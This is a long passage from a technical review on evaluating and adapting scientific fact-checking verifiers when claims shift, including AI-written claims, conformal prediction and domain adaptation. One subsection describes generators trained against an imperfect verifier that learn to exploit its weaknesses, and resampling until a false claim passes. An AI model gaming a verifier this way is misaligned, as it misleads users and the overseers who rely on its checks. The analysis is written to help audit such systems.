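Before labelling starts, the operator should also decide how to choose which claims to label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume a fixed sampling scheme. If earlier labels influence which claims people label next, the ordinary margin may be wrong, and the operator needs a version designed for adaptive sampling.

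### Errors and disagreement in the labels

All of these margins hold only if the human labels are right. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports in their own fields. Some claims with known answers were hidden among the others, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. Experts probably mislabel ordinary claims less often, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained an error the researchers had deliberately inserted. Even so, always answering "unsupported" would have been right on 84% of the hidden claims.

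Random label errors lower a good verifier's measured accuracy. If a verifier is right on 90% of claims with two possible verdicts, and 10% of the labels are wrong independently of its errors, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. More labels of the same quality would narrow the margin of error around 82%, not correct the estimate to 90%.

Huang and colleagues then showed the specialists an AI agent's verdicts and reasons and let them revise their labels. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after one round and 90.9% after three, with a stronger agent in each round. In the first round, no specialist corrected a mistake unless the agent was right. When the specialist had been right and the agent wrong, the specialist switched to the wrong answer about one time in six. Annotators in an audit should therefore label each claim before they see the verifier's verdict. Otherwise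 they may adopt some of its errors, which would make the verifier look more accurate than it is.

Rechecking only the claims on which the verifier and the labels disagree also favours the verifier. When Huang and colleagues did this for their own verifier on SciFact, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. Some of SciFact's labels are surely wrong or debatable, but the review could only raise the score, because nobody looked for claims where the verifier and the label were both wrong. A fair review would also include a random sample of the claims on which they agreed.

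Careful experts can also disagree. For *PremiseCheck* (2026), a paper on fact-checking scientific peer reviews, two of the researchers independently judged whether the errors in 178 review comments were factual. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement were 50%, that would mean they agreed on 85% of the comments. When annotators disagree, an operator can report accuracy as a range. If 300 of 400 verdicts are clearly right, 60 are clearly wrong and annotators disagree about the other 40, accuracy is between 75% and 85%, before accounting for sampling error.

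Expert labeling is slow. Huang and colleagues needed over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, including the later rounds of review, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, labeling 400 claims would take about 170 hours. Their experts had to search the literature, so judging a claim against a single abstract should be much faster. With 400 labels, an operator could cover 300 claims and have a second person label 100 of them. Compared with labeling 400 claims once, this would increase the margin of error only from 3.9 to 4.5 points at 80% accuracy, and the operator would also learn how often the annotators disagree.

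## Verifying claims that AI systems write or select

People wrote most of the claims in the datasets so far, but verifiers now also check text from language models, such as the AI-written research reports in Huang and colleagues' study. This can cause three problems. The wording and errors differ from those in human-written claims. Some claims are new, so no published study supports or refutes them. And a model can write many versions of a claim and keep one that the verifier accepts, in which case the verifier's mistakes help determine which false claims reach the user.

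### Claims taken from AI answers

SciHal, a 2025 competition, tested verifiers on claims from AI answers to scientific questions. Cao, Yu and Subbalakshmi (2025) describe the data and their entry in *Detecting Hallucinations in Scientific Claims*. The organisers chose 500 of more than 50,000 questions from real users in five fields. For each question, they retrieved 20 abstracts, had a language model write an answer from them, and split the answer into claims. To balance the labels, they also prompted a model to insert errors. Contestants had to decide whether the cited abstracts supported each claim, refuted it or did neither (NEI).

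Cao and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, for a written justification and a verdict, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state. Their entry was near the top of the leaderboard, with a weighted F1 of 0.59. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for each verdict in proportion to how common that verdict is.

That score probably understates how well the method would do on ordinary AI answers. An expert and a language model first labelled every claim, and the claims they agreed on went into one batch of training data. Another expert labelled the rest, which went into a second batch or the test set. The method had a macro-F1 of 86.2 on held-out claims from the agreed batch and 60.2 on those from the disputed batch, although both came from the same questions and the same kind of answer. The higher figure is too optimistic, because the agreed batch leaves out most claims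 that language models mislabel.

"Not enough information" (NEI) was the hardest verdict. With prompting alone, a Llama model correctly identified 86% of the supported claims in the disputed batch but only 24% of the NEI claims, and 55% of its "supported" verdicts were right. About 83% of the NEI claims in the training data were related to the abstracts but could not be settled from them. One would expect such claims when a model writes from retrieved abstracts and adds a detail of its own. Qiu and colleagues found that this kind of NEI claim was the hardest for verifiers trained on random evidence.

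The boundary between two of the labels was also unclear. The organisers' counts add up only if "missing information" is a type of refutation, but Cao and colleagues could not distinguish it from "related but unverifiable", which is a type of NEI. Although only 59 claims were labelled "missing information", a developer who moves a verifier to AI summaries will need a rule for claims that leave out a condition.

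AI-written claims may also lack cues that human wording provides. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, had 18 language models write paragraphs about 2,500 scientific concepts. Models fine-tuned on scientific papers used slightly more assertive wording than the general models they came from, but assigned lower probabilities to their own words on average. In the six models with complete results, assertive wording did not correlate with any measure of accuracy. A verifier that has learned to treat confident wording as a sign of accuracy would therefore get no useful information from that wording in these paragraphs.

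### Moving a verifier to another generator

The system that writes the claims, called the generator, can also change, and a new generator may differ only in its phrasing. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the example of a common checker for school maths problems, which looks for "The answer is" followed by a number and marks many correct answers wrong because they are worded differently.

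A verifier's error rate measured on one generator's claims may be badly wrong for another generator. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 generators on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The verifier was the original set of unit tests, and a larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's remaining errors are probably subtle ones that short tests don't cover.

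Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, seem to report the opposite, that weaker models produce more false positives. Iyengar presents the newer result as a replication of theirs, but Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model is right on 10% of 1,000 programs, the strong one on 85%, and the tests accept every correct program.

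| Generator | Right | Wrong | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 900 | 14 (1.5%) | 12% |
| Strong | 850 | 150 | 47 (31%) | 5% |

The strong model's errors are much harder to catch, but its accepted programs are still safer to use because it makes fewer errors.

Resetting the threshold can sometimes adapt a verifier that returns a score to a new generator. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which score answers, on maths answers from a small and a large Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the large model's wrong answers than of the small model's. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 did. This adjustment requires labelled answers from the new generator.

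Some verifiers transfer without adjustment. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had language models write small sets of Python functions that check an answer, for example whether its steps are consistent with its result. A search procedure revised each set using labelled answers from GPT-4.1. They then applied the finished checks, unchanged, to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five models that wrote checks.

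| Task | GPT-4.1's answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 68.2 | 74.1 |
| Programming | 57.6 | 58.3 |
| Function calls | 76.6 | 55.0 |
| Following instructions | 54.9 | 52.5 |

On three of the four tasks, the checks worked about as well or better on answers from the new generator, Flash-Lite. On function calls, where a model has to call software tools with the right inputs, the checks written by GPT-5.4 fell from 85.1 to 49.7. That fall may be less serious than it looks, because the scores appear to be macro-F1, and a verifier that gives every answer the same verdict scores 49.7 if about 99% of the answers have the same label. Four of the five unrevised sets of checks also scored exactly 49.7 on these answers. So nearly all of Flash-Lite's function calls were probably wrong, and the score would depend on the few exceptions.

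The experiment also didn't test new questions, because both generators answered the same ones. It included no checks developed on Flash-Lite's answers for comparison, so the table shows raw drops rather than transfer gaps.

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite change, with new questions and the same generator. Its detector is a small network that takes the internal state of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B in this test, and predicts whether the model's answer will be correct. The researchers trained it on one of four question-answering datasets and tested it on the others. When the detector used only the model's state for the question, its AUROC was mostly between 72 and 88. When it also used the state for the answer, the range was 75 to 93. Detectors trained and tested on the same dataset scored between 82 and 87 with the question alone and between 87 and 94 with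 the answer included, so the loss from switching datasets was often modest.

This kind of detector needs access to the generator's internal state, which commercial providers rarely give, and developers would have to train a new one for each generator. It also doesn't check claims against evidence. Bhatnagar and colleagues say it can detect when a model lacks knowledge, but not when the model learned something false in training or reasoned badly. If many papers repeat a mistaken finding, a model may well state it with no sign of uncertainty.

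Together, the two studies suggest that a verifier can still work when the generator or the questions change. But both used only questions with known answers, so neither tested a verifier on new scientific claims.

### Claims with no published evidence

An AI system that analyses data may report a relation that nobody has studied. A verifier that searches the literature should then return "not enough information" (NEI), whether the claim is a real discovery or a mistake. In practice, it may mistake a related study for evidence.

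Even for established topics, a true claim can look false if the fact-checking tool lacks a source that supports it. Abu Ahmad and colleagues scored the same AI-written paragraphs with two tools, one that compared each paragraph with a single review article and one that compared it with web search results. The scores had a correlation of only 0.22. This may be partly because the tools calculate scores differently, but a claim absent from one review article may well be supported elsewhere.

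The evidence for a new claim has to come from the data and code behind it. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026), a position paper on AI systems that do research, shows why a successful test on held-out data may not be enough. Eulig gave coding agents a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. Muons and electrons both produce flashes of light as they pass the detector, and the agents had to find a way to tell them apart by the arrival times of the photons.

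In the most open version of the task, three of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's time range. At a distance of 10 metres, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so a higher share indicated an electron. The agents explained that electrons produce a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives in a sharper initial burst.

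The rule works at 10 metres, but the explanation is false. A typical electron event at that distance had 114 photons and a typical muon event had 14. With more photons, a few are more likely to arrive very late and stretch the time range. If the last photon arrives after 200 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the range lasts 50 nanoseconds and contains nearly all the light. The rule therefore mostly measured the number of photons. Eulig recalculated the share on the same events with a fixed window of one nanosecond after the first photon, and the order reversed.

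| Share of photons | Electrons, 10 m | Muons, 10 m | Electrons, 25 m | Muons, 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the first 20–25% of the event's time range | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Within 1 ns of the first photon | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Held-out events from 10 metres would not have exposed the mistake, because electrons leave more photons in those events too. At 25 metres, both particles leave about four photons.

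The fixed-window result at 10 metres is stronger evidence against the agents' explanation than the tie at 25 metres. Four photons carry so little information that the fixed window barely separates the particles at 25 metres either. At 10 metres, where the rule worked, the fixed-window result contradicts the claim about a sharper burst.

### Testing the explanation in a neighbouring setting

Eulig proposes a check that needs only the agent's claim and a trusted source of data:

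1. Find the agent's explanation for why its rule works.
2. Derive a prediction from it, including the direction of the difference, for a nearby setting that the agent did not use as support.
3. Look up the data for that setting, or run the simulation once more.
4. If the prediction fails, send the claim to a person for review.

One agent preferred to distinguish muons from electrons by the spread of their arrival times. Its explanation implied a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds for muons, but its data gave 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 metres, barely more than for electrons. Another agent called the spread a robust indicator, although in its run at 25 metres the spread was larger for electrons than for muons. A verifier that reads only the written argument could easily approve both claims, because only the data contradict them.

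In 28 runs, Eulig found seven cases of a correct result with a wrong explanation, three of them with Gemini models. The paper's general check flagged four of the seven. It missed the three agents that used the relative time window, though their mistake is the paper's clearest example of the problem. Eulig found that mistake only by recalculating the result with a measure already known to work, and nobody would have such a measure for a truly new problem.

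The evidence for the check is preliminary. It comes from one simulation, and Eulig judged all the cases alone before designing the check. A claim may pass with a wrong explanation that happens to predict the right direction in the setting tested. In medicine or ecology, testing a neighbouring setting might also require a new study instead of one more simulation.

Eulig accepts that held-out data are sufficient when people will use a rule under the conditions in which they validated it, as with a classifier that stays in one setting. If the detector will only record particles at 10 metres, the agents' rule sorts them well and their wrong explanation does no harm. But Eulig argues that scientific claims usually extend to conditions that nobody has tested, where no held-out data exist.

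Both positions seem right, but about different claims. The agents' data support the claim that "this share separates the particles at 10 metres" but refute the claim that "electrons produce a sharper initial burst". A verifier that gives one verdict on the whole report has to get one of these claims wrong. It is better to judge the observed result, the range of conditions and the explanation separately, each against the data that bear on it.

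### When the verifier chooses the claims

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of false claims. If an AI system submits one false claim, the chance of a wrong acceptance is 10%. If it submits n independent false claims, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − (1 − 0.10)ⁿ

If a verifier accepts each false claim with a 10% chance, independently of the others, and an AI system submits 20 false claims, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. To keep that chance at 5%, the verifier would have to accept no more than about 0.26% of false claims. A user who sees only the accepted claim can't tell how many attempts came before it.

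Most generators also produce true claims. Iyengar gives a formula for a system that makes N attempts at a question and submits one of the accepted answers at random. With p as the share of attempts that are true, τ as the share of true attempts that the verifier accepts and f as the share of false ones that it accepts:

chance of submitting a true answer = (τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = τp + f(1 − p)

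Suppose 20% of attempts are true (p), and the verifier accepts 90% of true attempts (τ) and 10% of false ones (f). The chance that it accepts any one attempt, s, is then 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. With one attempt, the system submits a true answer 18% of the time, a false one 8% of the time and nothing otherwise. With 20 attempts, it almost always submits an answer, which is true 69% of the time (0.18 / 0.26) and false 31% of the time. Further attempts don't raise the 69%. At least one of the 20 attempts is true 99% of the time, but the verifier can't reliably pick it out.

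In this example, an accepted answer is equally likely to be true however many attempts it took. But when questions differ in difficulty, answers accepted after more attempts are less likely to be true. Suppose the same verifier handles equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and the generator's attempts are true 80% of the time on the easy ones and 1% on the hard ones. If the system makes one attempt per question, 86% of the accepted answers are true. If it makes up to 20 attempts and stops at the first acceptance, only 55% of the accepted answers are true. Nearly all the easy questions are finished after a few attempts, so the later acceptances come from hard questions, where only 8% of accepted answers are true.

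Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in programming tasks. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and slowly for some other models. When they set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. They tested only code, but the arithmetic applies to any verifier that accepts some false answers.

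*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same for mathematical answers. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, the share that were false rose with the number of attempts the generator had needed. Language models that did the same rechecking underestimated this share. An audit of AI-generated claims should therefore record the number of attempts behind each claim, and people should check those that took many.

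Some systems submit the answer with the highest score instead of any accepted answer. Their success depends on how accurately the verifier scores the highest-ranked answers. Iyengar tried this with a score that combines many judges and reward models. On a set of maths problems, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, slightly less than with a single judge. A selection method that works well in one field may do worse than a simpler one in another.

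### Correlated errors

The 88% figure assumes that the verifier's errors on the 20 claims are independent. If the claims are 20 rewordings of one false statement, and the verifier gives them all the same verdict, the chance that any gets through is only 10%. But if the verifier accepts one, it accepts all 20, so the expected number of wrong acceptances is two in both cases. Correlated errors therefore make a search less likely to find a false claim that passes, and they make repeated acceptance much weaker evidence of truth.

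A second opinion adds less when language-model judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. In Iyengar's maths data, an average judge accepted about 51% of wrong answers. If eight such judges erred independently, at least six would accept a given wrong answer about 15% of the time. In the data, this happened for a third of the wrong answers.

A majority vote raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong if it increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine calls.

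| Questions | Acceptance of wrong answers | Acceptance of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | × 1.05 | × 1.03 |
| Science (GPQA) | × 0.75 | × 1.07 |

The extra calls barely changed final accuracy on the maths problems, but on the science questions they raised it by 1.2 points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64. Developers can find out whether extra calls would help with their own claims by labelling a small sample and asking several judges about each one.

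### Training against the verifier

A generator can also learn from the verdicts, by revising rejected claims or through training that rewards accepted ones. Its false claims are then no longer a random sample of false claims. If the verifier has learned to associate "not" with refuted claims, the generator can get more claims accepted by avoiding the word. If the verifier tends to accept text that resembles the abstract, it may accept a claim that copies the abstract's wording but gets a qualification wrong.

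Suppose that half of a generator's claims are true, and that the verifier accepts 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Then 90% of the accepted claims are true. Now suppose that training makes the false claims more convincing, so the verifier accepts 40% of them, but half of the generator's claims are still true. The share of accepted claims that are true falls to 69%, while the overall acceptance rate rises from 50% to 65%, which an operator could mistake for progress.

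Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit its weaknesses, but they did not test this. Feedback can also help. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had GPT-4.1 run their learned checks on a draft before answering, its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on instruction following and from 36.7% to 43.3% on competition maths. They had developed the checks on GPT-4.1's answers to the same benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

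These gains are more credible because they were measured with the benchmarks' own evaluators rather than the checks GPT-4.1 had used. Stroebl and colleagues likewise selected programs with one set of tests and judged them with a larger set. If they had used the first set for both, every accepted program would have counted as correct.

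## Choosing a response when the claims have shifted

An operator who finds that a verifier does worse on new claims can correct its scores, retrain it, replace it or let it abstain. Each option repairs a particular fault and can do harm if used for a different one. Correcting the scores takes the least work because it leaves the model unchanged, but the operator needs some evidence of what has changed in the claims.

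### Correcting for a changed mix of verdicts

Under label shift, the operator can estimate the new verdict shares without labels, using Lipton and colleagues' result that error rates within each true label stay the same. With r as the share of true claims that it accepts, f as the share of false claims that it accepts, and a as the share of all new claims that it accepts:

share of true claims = (a − f) / (r − f)

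Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If it accepts 18% of the new claims, then the fraction of new claims that are true is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. With three verdicts, the operator uses the full table of source error rates to solve a set of such equations.

The correction then multiplies each verdict's probability by the ratio of its new share to its source share, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

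corrected P(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) × (new share of y / source share of y)

Suppose the source claims were 40% supported, 20% refuted and 40% NEI, and the new ones are 20%, 20% and 60%. A verifier gives one claim probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. Multiplying these by the ratios of new to source shares (0.5, 1 and 1.5) gives 0.25, 0.10 and 0.60, which rescale to 26%, 11% and 63%. The verdict changes from supported to NEI. The source shares must come from the data on which the verifier learned its probabilities, including any irrelevant abstracts that developers added to the training set.

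A weak verifier makes the estimate very imprecise. With 1,000 new claims, the 10% in the first example has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the verifier accepted 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, the margin would be about 15 points, because the formula divides by a much smaller number.

The method fails if P(x|y) has also changed, and can push the scores in the wrong direction. Suppose half the new claims are true, as before, but the false ones come from a harder field where the verifier accepts 30% of them. It accepts 60% of all claims, so the formula estimates that 62.5% are true. The correction then raises every support score, even though the operator should be accepting fewer claims because the share of accepted claims that are true has fallen from 90% to 75%. Labelling 200 random claims would probably expose the mistake, since only about half would be true.

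### Recalibrating on target labels

If the verdicts are mostly right but the confidence is too high, the operator can recalibrate the scores with labelled target claims. A simple method, temperature scaling, divides the verifier's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. The operator chooses the T that gives the correct verdicts on the labelled claims the highest overall probability.

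Raw scores of 3 for supported, 1 for not enough information and 0 for refuted give "supported" a probability of 84%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 lowers this to 63%. Every claim keeps the same verdict, so accuracy doesn't change, but thresholds on confidence become more reliable.

A hundred or two labels are probably enough to fit one number, such as a temperature. But a single temperature can't help if the verifier is overconfident about one verdict and underconfident about another. A separate adjustment for each verdict can fix that and also correct for changes in how common each verdict is, but it needs a fair number of labels for every verdict. No recalibration helps when the scores barely separate right verdicts from wrong ones, as with GPT-4.1-mini's answer probabilities on SciFact.

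### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of verdicts instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct verdict. The operator first gives each of n labelled calibration claims a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the verifier gave to the correct verdict. For an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

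With 99 calibration claims and α = 0.10, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, the set for a new claim includes every verdict with a probability of at least 0.25. A claim with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 gets one verdict. A claim with probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 gets two, and an operator could pass it to a person.

The guarantee holds however accurate the verifier is. If the new claim comes from the same distribution as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it falls within the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. But the guarantee is only an average over all claims. If a tenth of claims are refuted, the sets could contain the correct verdict for only half of those and 94.5% of the rest, and still reach 90% overall.

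After a shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely. If a quarter of the new claims have scores above 0.75, the sets contain the correct verdict only 75% of the time, and the output does not show this.

For covariate shift, the operator can give more weight to calibration claims that resemble the new ones. The weight is the density ratio, which is how common a kind of claim is among the new claims divided by how common it is among the calibration claims. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart can estimate this ratio. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, a claim with an 80% estimated probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The threshold then becomes the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α of the total, which includes the new claim's own weight.

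Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain why this works poorly for text in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. Density ratios are very hard to estimate for long, varied inputs, and a large shift can give the new claim most of the weight. Suppose the calibration weights add up to 20 and the new claim's weight is 5. The new claim then has 5 / 25 = 20% of the weight, more than the allowed 10%. No calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold, so the set contains all three verdicts, which guarantees that it includes the correct one but makes it useless.

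Lin and colleagues estimate the ratios from embeddings instead of text, and replace the new claim's weight with the largest calibration weight. If that weight is 1.5, the new claim's share of the total falls to 1.5 / 21.5 = 7%, and the prediction set can be informative again. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, they report more reliable coverage than with standard conformal prediction, especially under large shifts. Their method needs a batch of unlabelled target claims, and it can't help much if nothing in the calibration set resembles the new claims. It also doesn't protect against a new labelling rule, because the calibration labels still follow the old one.

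### Conformal filtering of AI-written answers

A related method removes doubtful claims from text written by a language model. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced it in 2024, according to *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025). A program splits each answer into claims, and a verifier scores them. For each calibration answer, the method finds the lowest cut-off that leaves only factual claims, then uses the same ranking rule to choose the final cut-off from these. With α = 0.15, at least 85% of filtered answers should contain no false claims.

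In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that write answers from retrieved documents (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). They found that the guarantee did not hold under distribution shifts or with distractors, and concluded that calibration data must closely match the conditions of use. They gave the models enough reference text to answer each question, so the tests don't show how much worse the results would be if the retriever also performed worse on new questions.

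They also found that strict filtering often removed everything. An empty answer counts as factual because it contains no false claims. If 85 of 100 filtered answers count as factual but 40 of the 100 are empty, only 45 of the 60 non-empty answers, or 75%, are free of errors. An operator should therefore report both how many answers are empty and the error rate among the rest. Small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored the claims at least as well as prompted language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

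The guarantee can also fail when the claims stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets, varying temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, and quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Changing these settings after calibration altered the scores, so tests that used the same settings throughout substantially overstated reliability in use. An operator who compresses a verifier to save money should calibrate it again.

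### Training for new language and topics

When the verifier misjudges new claims even with the right evidence, it probably needs training on data closer to those claims. Pan and colleagues and the earlier MultiVerS experiments compare several ways to do this. The models they tested are old, so the results are more useful for comparing types of training data than for predicting how a current model would score.

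Pan and colleagues trained three models on Wikipedia claims: BERT, a general language model from 2018, and BioBERT and SciBERT, which have the same design but were pretrained on scientific text. Averaged over the science, climate and health datasets, macro-F1 was 29.2 with BERT, 35.4 with BioBERT and 32.9 with SciBERT. Much of BioBERT's gain came where BERT did very poorly. It gained 11.4 points among models trained on FEVER's long paragraphs, where BERT averaged only 17.6, and 3.6 points among the others. When trained on FEVER's evidence sentences, BioBERT scored 38.4 on SciFact, slightly below BERT's 39.7, while the larger RoBERTa scored 56.2 without any pretraining specific to science. A stronger general model may therefore help more than a small specialised one.

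They also trained a program on FEVER to write claims with a chosen verdict from a piece of evidence, and used it to write six claims for each piece of target evidence. The table gives the macro-F1 of a verifier trained on FEVER or on these generated claims, before and after further training on 150 labelled target examples, 50 for each verdict.

| Target | FEVER | Generated claims | FEVER, then 150 target examples | Generated claims, then 150 target examples |
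|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, sentences | 56.2 | 54.6 | 76.4 | 59.0 |
| SciFact, abstracts | 45.0 | 47.8 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| Climate-FEVER, sentences | 48.7 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Climate-FEVER, paragraphs | 45.0 | 46.5 | 55.1 | 46.9 |
| PubHealth | 21.6 | 69.8 | 40.9 | 70.5 |

Pan and colleagues report that the generated claims improved performance by 24.9% on average, but nearly all of the improvement came from PubHealth. On the other four rows, the average gain was 1.5 points, and the score on SciFact sentences fell. About 30% of the generated claims did not match their intended verdict, which probably limited their value. On PubHealth, the generated claims may have helped mainly by exposing the verifier to journalists' judgements, an unfamiliar kind of evidence.

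Real target examples helped on all five rows, by an average of 15 points for the FEVER model. Collecting 150 of them, with equal numbers of each verdict, can require labeling many more claims. If only 10% of incoming claims are refuted, annotators have to label about 500 random claims to find 50 refuted ones. A verifier trained on equal numbers of each verdict also needs its scores corrected for the actual proportions among incoming claims.

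In the MultiVerS experiments, Wadden and colleagues made training data from existing scientific papers, an approach called weak supervision. They treated titles that state a finding, such as "Vitamin B6 supplementation increases immune responses in critically ill patients", as claims that the paper's abstract supports, and created refuted claims automatically. They converted questions about clinical trials in a similar way, and the two sources together gave nearly 66,000 claims without new annotation. The F1 scores below measure how well a system finds abstracts that support or refute a claim and labels them correctly.

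| Training | HealthVer | COVIDFact | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 1.3 | 25.2 | 23.9 |
| FEVER and weakly labelled science | 30.7 | 47.2 | 46.7 |
| FEVER, then 45 target claims | 53.4 | 74.4 | 54.5 |
| FEVER and weakly labelled science, then 45 target claims | 54.7 | 69.7 | 63.3 |
| The same, then all target claims | 77.6 | 77.3 | 72.5 |

Weakly labelled scientific claims were valuable when the developers had no target claims. But 45 labelled target claims improved performance more than all 66,000 weakly labelled ones on every dataset, and adding the weakly labelled claims to those 45 clearly helped only on SciFact. The COVIDFact column is less informative than it looks, because all its abstracts support or refute their claims and about 68% of the claims are refuted, so always answering "refuted" would score about 68.

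Wadden and colleagues conclude that a few target examples can recalibrate a model from another domain but can't teach it the task. The score of 1.3 on HealthVer is consistent with poor calibration, because it came mainly from very low recall. The model may have ranked the evidence reasonably well but returned NEI too readily. An operator with 45 labelled claims could check this by resetting the thresholds before retraining the model.

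If the verifier ignores its evidence, training it on more target claims is unlikely to be enough. REAL addresses that fault more directly by training on inputs without the evidence.

### Adapting the retriever and verifier without target labels

Karisani and Ji adapted both parts of a pipeline using only unlabelled claims and documents from the new topic. For the retriever, they proceeded in four steps:

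1. A language model writes three claims for each target document, and the retriever practises matching claims to documents.
2. The retriever trains on labelled source claims, with separate encoders for claims and documents.
3. A copy of the claim encoder trains on target claims while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell its vectors from those of source claims. The copy changes until its vectors are hard to distinguish from the source ones.
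4. A copy of the document encoder goes through the same process.

This adversarial training lets the retriever apply what it learned on the source to new vocabulary. Across the six pairs of topics from the MultiFC dataset, it raised NDCG@10 from 68.5 to 78.4. An older method that relies on the generated claims without the adversarial steps reached 77.4, so most of the gain probably came from those claims.

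To train the verifier, Karisani and Ji penalized differences between the source and target embeddings and presented each claim-document pair in both orders. They argue that language models often fail to infer "B is A" from "A is B", and that reversal is safe in fact-checking. When the verifier had all the relevant documents, leaving out the reversed pairs lowered macro-F1 by 0.5 points on one pair of topics and 1.4 on another. Reversal seems riskier for scientific claims. A study of women over 60 may support a claim about some adults, but the general claim doesn't establish the study's result. A verifier that learns to ignore direction could miss such mismatches.

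The full pipeline improved in all eight scenarios. The table adds the share of supported claims in each topic, calculated from their counts.

| Source → target | Share supported | Macro-F1 without adaptation | With adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General → news (Snopes) | 19% → 14% | 38.3 | 44.0 | 5.7 |
| News → general (Snopes) | 14% → 19% | 39.1 | 43.5 | 4.4 |
| Miscellaneous → sensitive | 33% → 29% | 60.7 | 64.8 | 4.1 |
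| Politics → sensitive | 33% → 29% | 60.5 | 64.3 | 3.8 |
| Politics → business | 33% → 48% | 57.3 | 60.3 | 3.0 |
| Miscellaneous → business | 33% → 48% | 58.3 | 60.5 | 2.2 |
| Miscellaneous → arts | 33% → 9% | 59.0 | 59.5 | 0.5 |
| Politics → arts | 33% → 9% | 61.0 | 61.5 | 0.5 |

Karisani and Ji treat label shift as outside their study, but the verdict shares do differ between their topics, and the gains are smallest where they differ most. This would be expected of methods that make the source and target embeddings similar. If 33% of source claims are supported and only 9% of target claims are, matching the two sets of embeddings pushes some refuted claims towards the region the verifier classifies as supported. Eight scenarios with five target topics can't establish that this is the reason, but an operator should estimate the new verdict shares before using such a method.

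One of their changes needs no training. The pipeline gives the first of ten retrieved documents about 29% of the weight and the tenth 1%, instead of counting all ten equally. When the claims shifted from news to general topics, removing this weighting lowered performance by 2.2 points, while removing the verifier's adaptation lowered it by 3.1.

### Replacing the verifier with a general model or a search agent

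A general language model with no task training can't overfit a source dataset, but its prompt still has to suit the claims. In *Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues gave five older models 138 scientific claims from fact-checking sites and science news, each with an abstract. Refuted claims were generally the hardest. Worked examples with reasoning raised GPT-3.5's F1 on supported claims from 0.64 to as much as 0.82, while GPT-4 did best without examples (0.87) and fell to between 0.70 and 0.76 with them. With so few claims, the exact differences mean little, but a prompt that helps one model can evidently hurt another. Operators should choose the prompt by testing on labelled target claims, as they would a threshold.

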